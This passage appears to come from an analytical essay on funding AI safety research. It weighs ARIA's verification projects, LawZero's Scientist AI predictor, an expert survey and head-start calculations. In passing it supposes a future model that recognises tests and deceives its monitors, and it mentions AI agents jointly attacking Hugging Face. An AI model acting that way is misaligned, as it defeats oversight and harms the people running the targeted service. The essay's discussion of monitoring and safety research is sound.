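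AMI is a better comparison because it is also trying a different design. Its investors provided about 13 times ARIA's budget and nearly five times the most that Canada and Germany may give LawZero. So private money is available for unconventional AI when investors expect it to be profitable. They still might not have funded Scientist AI, since LawZero is a nonprofit and can't offer them a share of the profits. Their investment also isn't evidence about whether AMI's design is safer. Investors will fund a design that might be more capable, which leaves public and charitable funders to support research into whether a design is safe.

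### Would somebody else have paid?

By 2026, several organisations were funding work very similar to that in ARIA's cybersecurity call, without money from ARIA. In RAND's project, the verification company Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. aim to cut the time for verifying old infrastructure software from person-years to person-days. Smith reports that Anthropic used Claude to verify 123 libraries. Google DeepMind used agents to prove security properties of Signal's code.

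The value of a grant in such a crowded field is mostly a head start. Suppose there is a 95% chance that somebody else would have produced the same verified program six months later, and a 5% chance that nobody would have done so for five years. The grant then brings the program forward by an average of

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 ≈ 0.7 years.

For a programme that companies are less likely to pursue, the first figure might be 60% and the second 40%. The average head start is then 2.3 years, more than three times as long, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the case where nobody else acts. These probabilities are invented, but in general a public funder should look for useful work that companies have little reason to do, even if that work is less impressive.

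*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, a forum post advising philanthropists, recommends securing products whose makers have too little incentive to do so themselves, such as industrial control systems and the software used by small banks and hospitals. It also recommends funding a fellowship to train many more specialists quickly. One of its measures for evaluating spending is how many critical systems each expert can secure. This would be a useful measure for ARIA too, because a team could write many proofs without making any hospital safer.

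ARIA has yet to announce the winners of its cybersecurity call, but one funded project is already public. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, which involves researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. They want to verify the software that receives people's questions, runs a language model on shared chips and returns the answers. To save time, this software reuses earlier calculations and handles many customers' questions together. A fault could take the service down or break the separation between different customers' data. The researchers aim to prove that the fast version gives the same results as a simple mathematical description of the model.

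Keystone could make widely used AI services more reliable, but it would do so by improving the infrastructure of mainstream AI. It would not make a model's answers safer, since the proof would still hold if the software copied a harmful answer perfectly. AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to prevent crashes and leaks, and might have done some of this work privately. ARIA's money makes the most difference if smaller providers can use the verified software, or if outsiders can inspect proofs that companies would otherwise have kept private.

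The case for counterfactual impact is stronger for the 2024 theory projects. Progress at the leading AI companies made only the specialised proof-finding AI that ARIA cancelled redundant. The theory projects are still useful because an AI that can easily search for proofs is more helpful to someone who has a good language for describing a system such as a power grid.

LawZero's position is more mixed. Its guardrail has to keep up with better agents, and companies are improving their own monitors. But better language models could help LawZero mark its training text, although any bias in them could enter the predictor's evidence.

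Companies have so far shown little interest in training a large predictor like Scientist AI, which never learns from the results of its answers. That makes LawZero's research more likely than another set of software proofs to be work that companies would not have done on their own. Their lack of interest may also mean that they have considered the idea and expect it to fail. Only the comparison of small models that Bengio has promised can begin to distinguish between these explanations.

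### Where experts would put the next US$10m

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for spending the money on mainstream models. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated areas of technical AI safety and security research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. They rated importance by whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than US$10bn, and tractability by whether an extra US$10m over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

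Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about better tests for dangerous abilities. Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents also scored well, with 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, or 19.7 overall. Both kinds of work deal with models people already use, and a company can apply the results to its next release. The experts also worried about groups of AI agents interacting, more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together.

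The exact ranking could easily have been different. The top area, which studies how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored a perfect 5 for importance from three people. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place. The score for monitoring agents is more reliable because nine people rated that area. Only about one in ten of the 515 invited researchers took part, and they rated areas in which they had expertise, so many were in effect judging their own field.

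The design of the survey also favours mainstream models. O'Brien and colleagues took their list of research areas largely from work on the safety of language models, and recruited many of the experts from people who had published in those areas. Two years and US$10m is a poor test of a plan to replace the usual way of training AI; C$300m is about 21 times as much. The survey team acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage slow or expensive research.

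The researchers found eight areas that experts considered very important but unlikely to make much progress with US$10m in two years. One was eliciting latent knowledge, which LawZero has partly addressed. The researchers think these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. They also warn that, without better guidance, funders may follow the best-known laboratories and the prevailing approach, and overlook less visible work that could achieve more.

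A simple calculation shows how much safety an unusual design must produce to match mainstream projects. Suppose each US$10m project on mainstream models has a 50% chance of producing one unit of safety. Eight projects cost US$80m and produce four units on average. An unusual design that also costs US$80m and has a 5% chance of working must produce 80 units when it succeeds, because 5% of 80 is four.

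The requirement is much lower if the funder can stop early. Say the first US$20m reveals a fatal problem in 80% of cases, and the funder spends the remaining US$60m only in the other 20%. The average cost falls to

20 + 0.2 × 60 = US$32m.

Mainstream projects would produce 1.6 units for that money, so a success now has to be worth only 32 units. This is the strongest argument for small, high-risk grants, but it depends on the funder being willing to stop funding. ARIA has shown that it is willing. Canada and Germany haven't said what would make them stop funding LawZero.

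Funders have another reason not to spend everything on mainstream models. If a future model learned to recognise tests and deceive its monitors, a dozen projects that rely on those methods could fail together. A design that works differently might not fail with them, and that possibility is worth a limited amount of money even if the design is unlikely to succeed. But monitoring can reduce harm from the agents that companies are selling today, while LawZero plans its first working products for 2027. It makes sense for most safety funders to spend the larger share on mainstream models and to release money for a new design as it passes tests.

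### What outsiders can check

Several claims are already open to inspection, and others will stay out of reach until ARIA, LawZero or the governments release more.

| Question | What anyone can do now | What outsiders still need |
|---|---|---|
| Was ARIA right to cancel the £18m award? | Compare the skills it was meant to buy with those of current models | The applications and the reviewers' opinions |
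| Do ARIA's tools work? | Read the theory and try any software and proofs that the teams release | The red team's results, including successful attacks |
| Does ARIA's spending fit its budget? | Add up the calls and compare them with £59m | Awards and spending for each strand on the same basis |
| Is LawZero's safety argument sound? | Check the proofs and question their assumptions | The program that marks the training text, and a trained predictor |
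| Is Scientist AI as capable as an ordinary model? | Very little | Results for small models trained on the same data by both methods |
| Can LawZero resist pressure from its funders? | Look up its directors' other posts | The funding agreement with Canada and Germany |

ARIA has set itself a high standard, which makes one of these checks easier. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* envisions AI that works faster than a human team, on larger systems and with stronger guarantees. Outsiders can compare this with the human effort to verify the seL4 operating-system core, whose 10,000 lines took 11 person-years. If five people and their AI agents verified a similar program in one six-week cycle, they would use about 0.6 person-years, or roughly a nineteenth of the labour. The comparison would be fair only if their proof established as much as seL4's.

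Researchers elsewhere could also start to test LawZero's central claim without waiting for its predictor. They could train many small networks using LawZero's published principles, each from a different random starting point, and count how many make the same harmful mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 network in 10,000 is dangerous, they would have to train about 30,000 networks and find no dangerous ones. That result would be encouraging but would not prove that a much larger network is safe.
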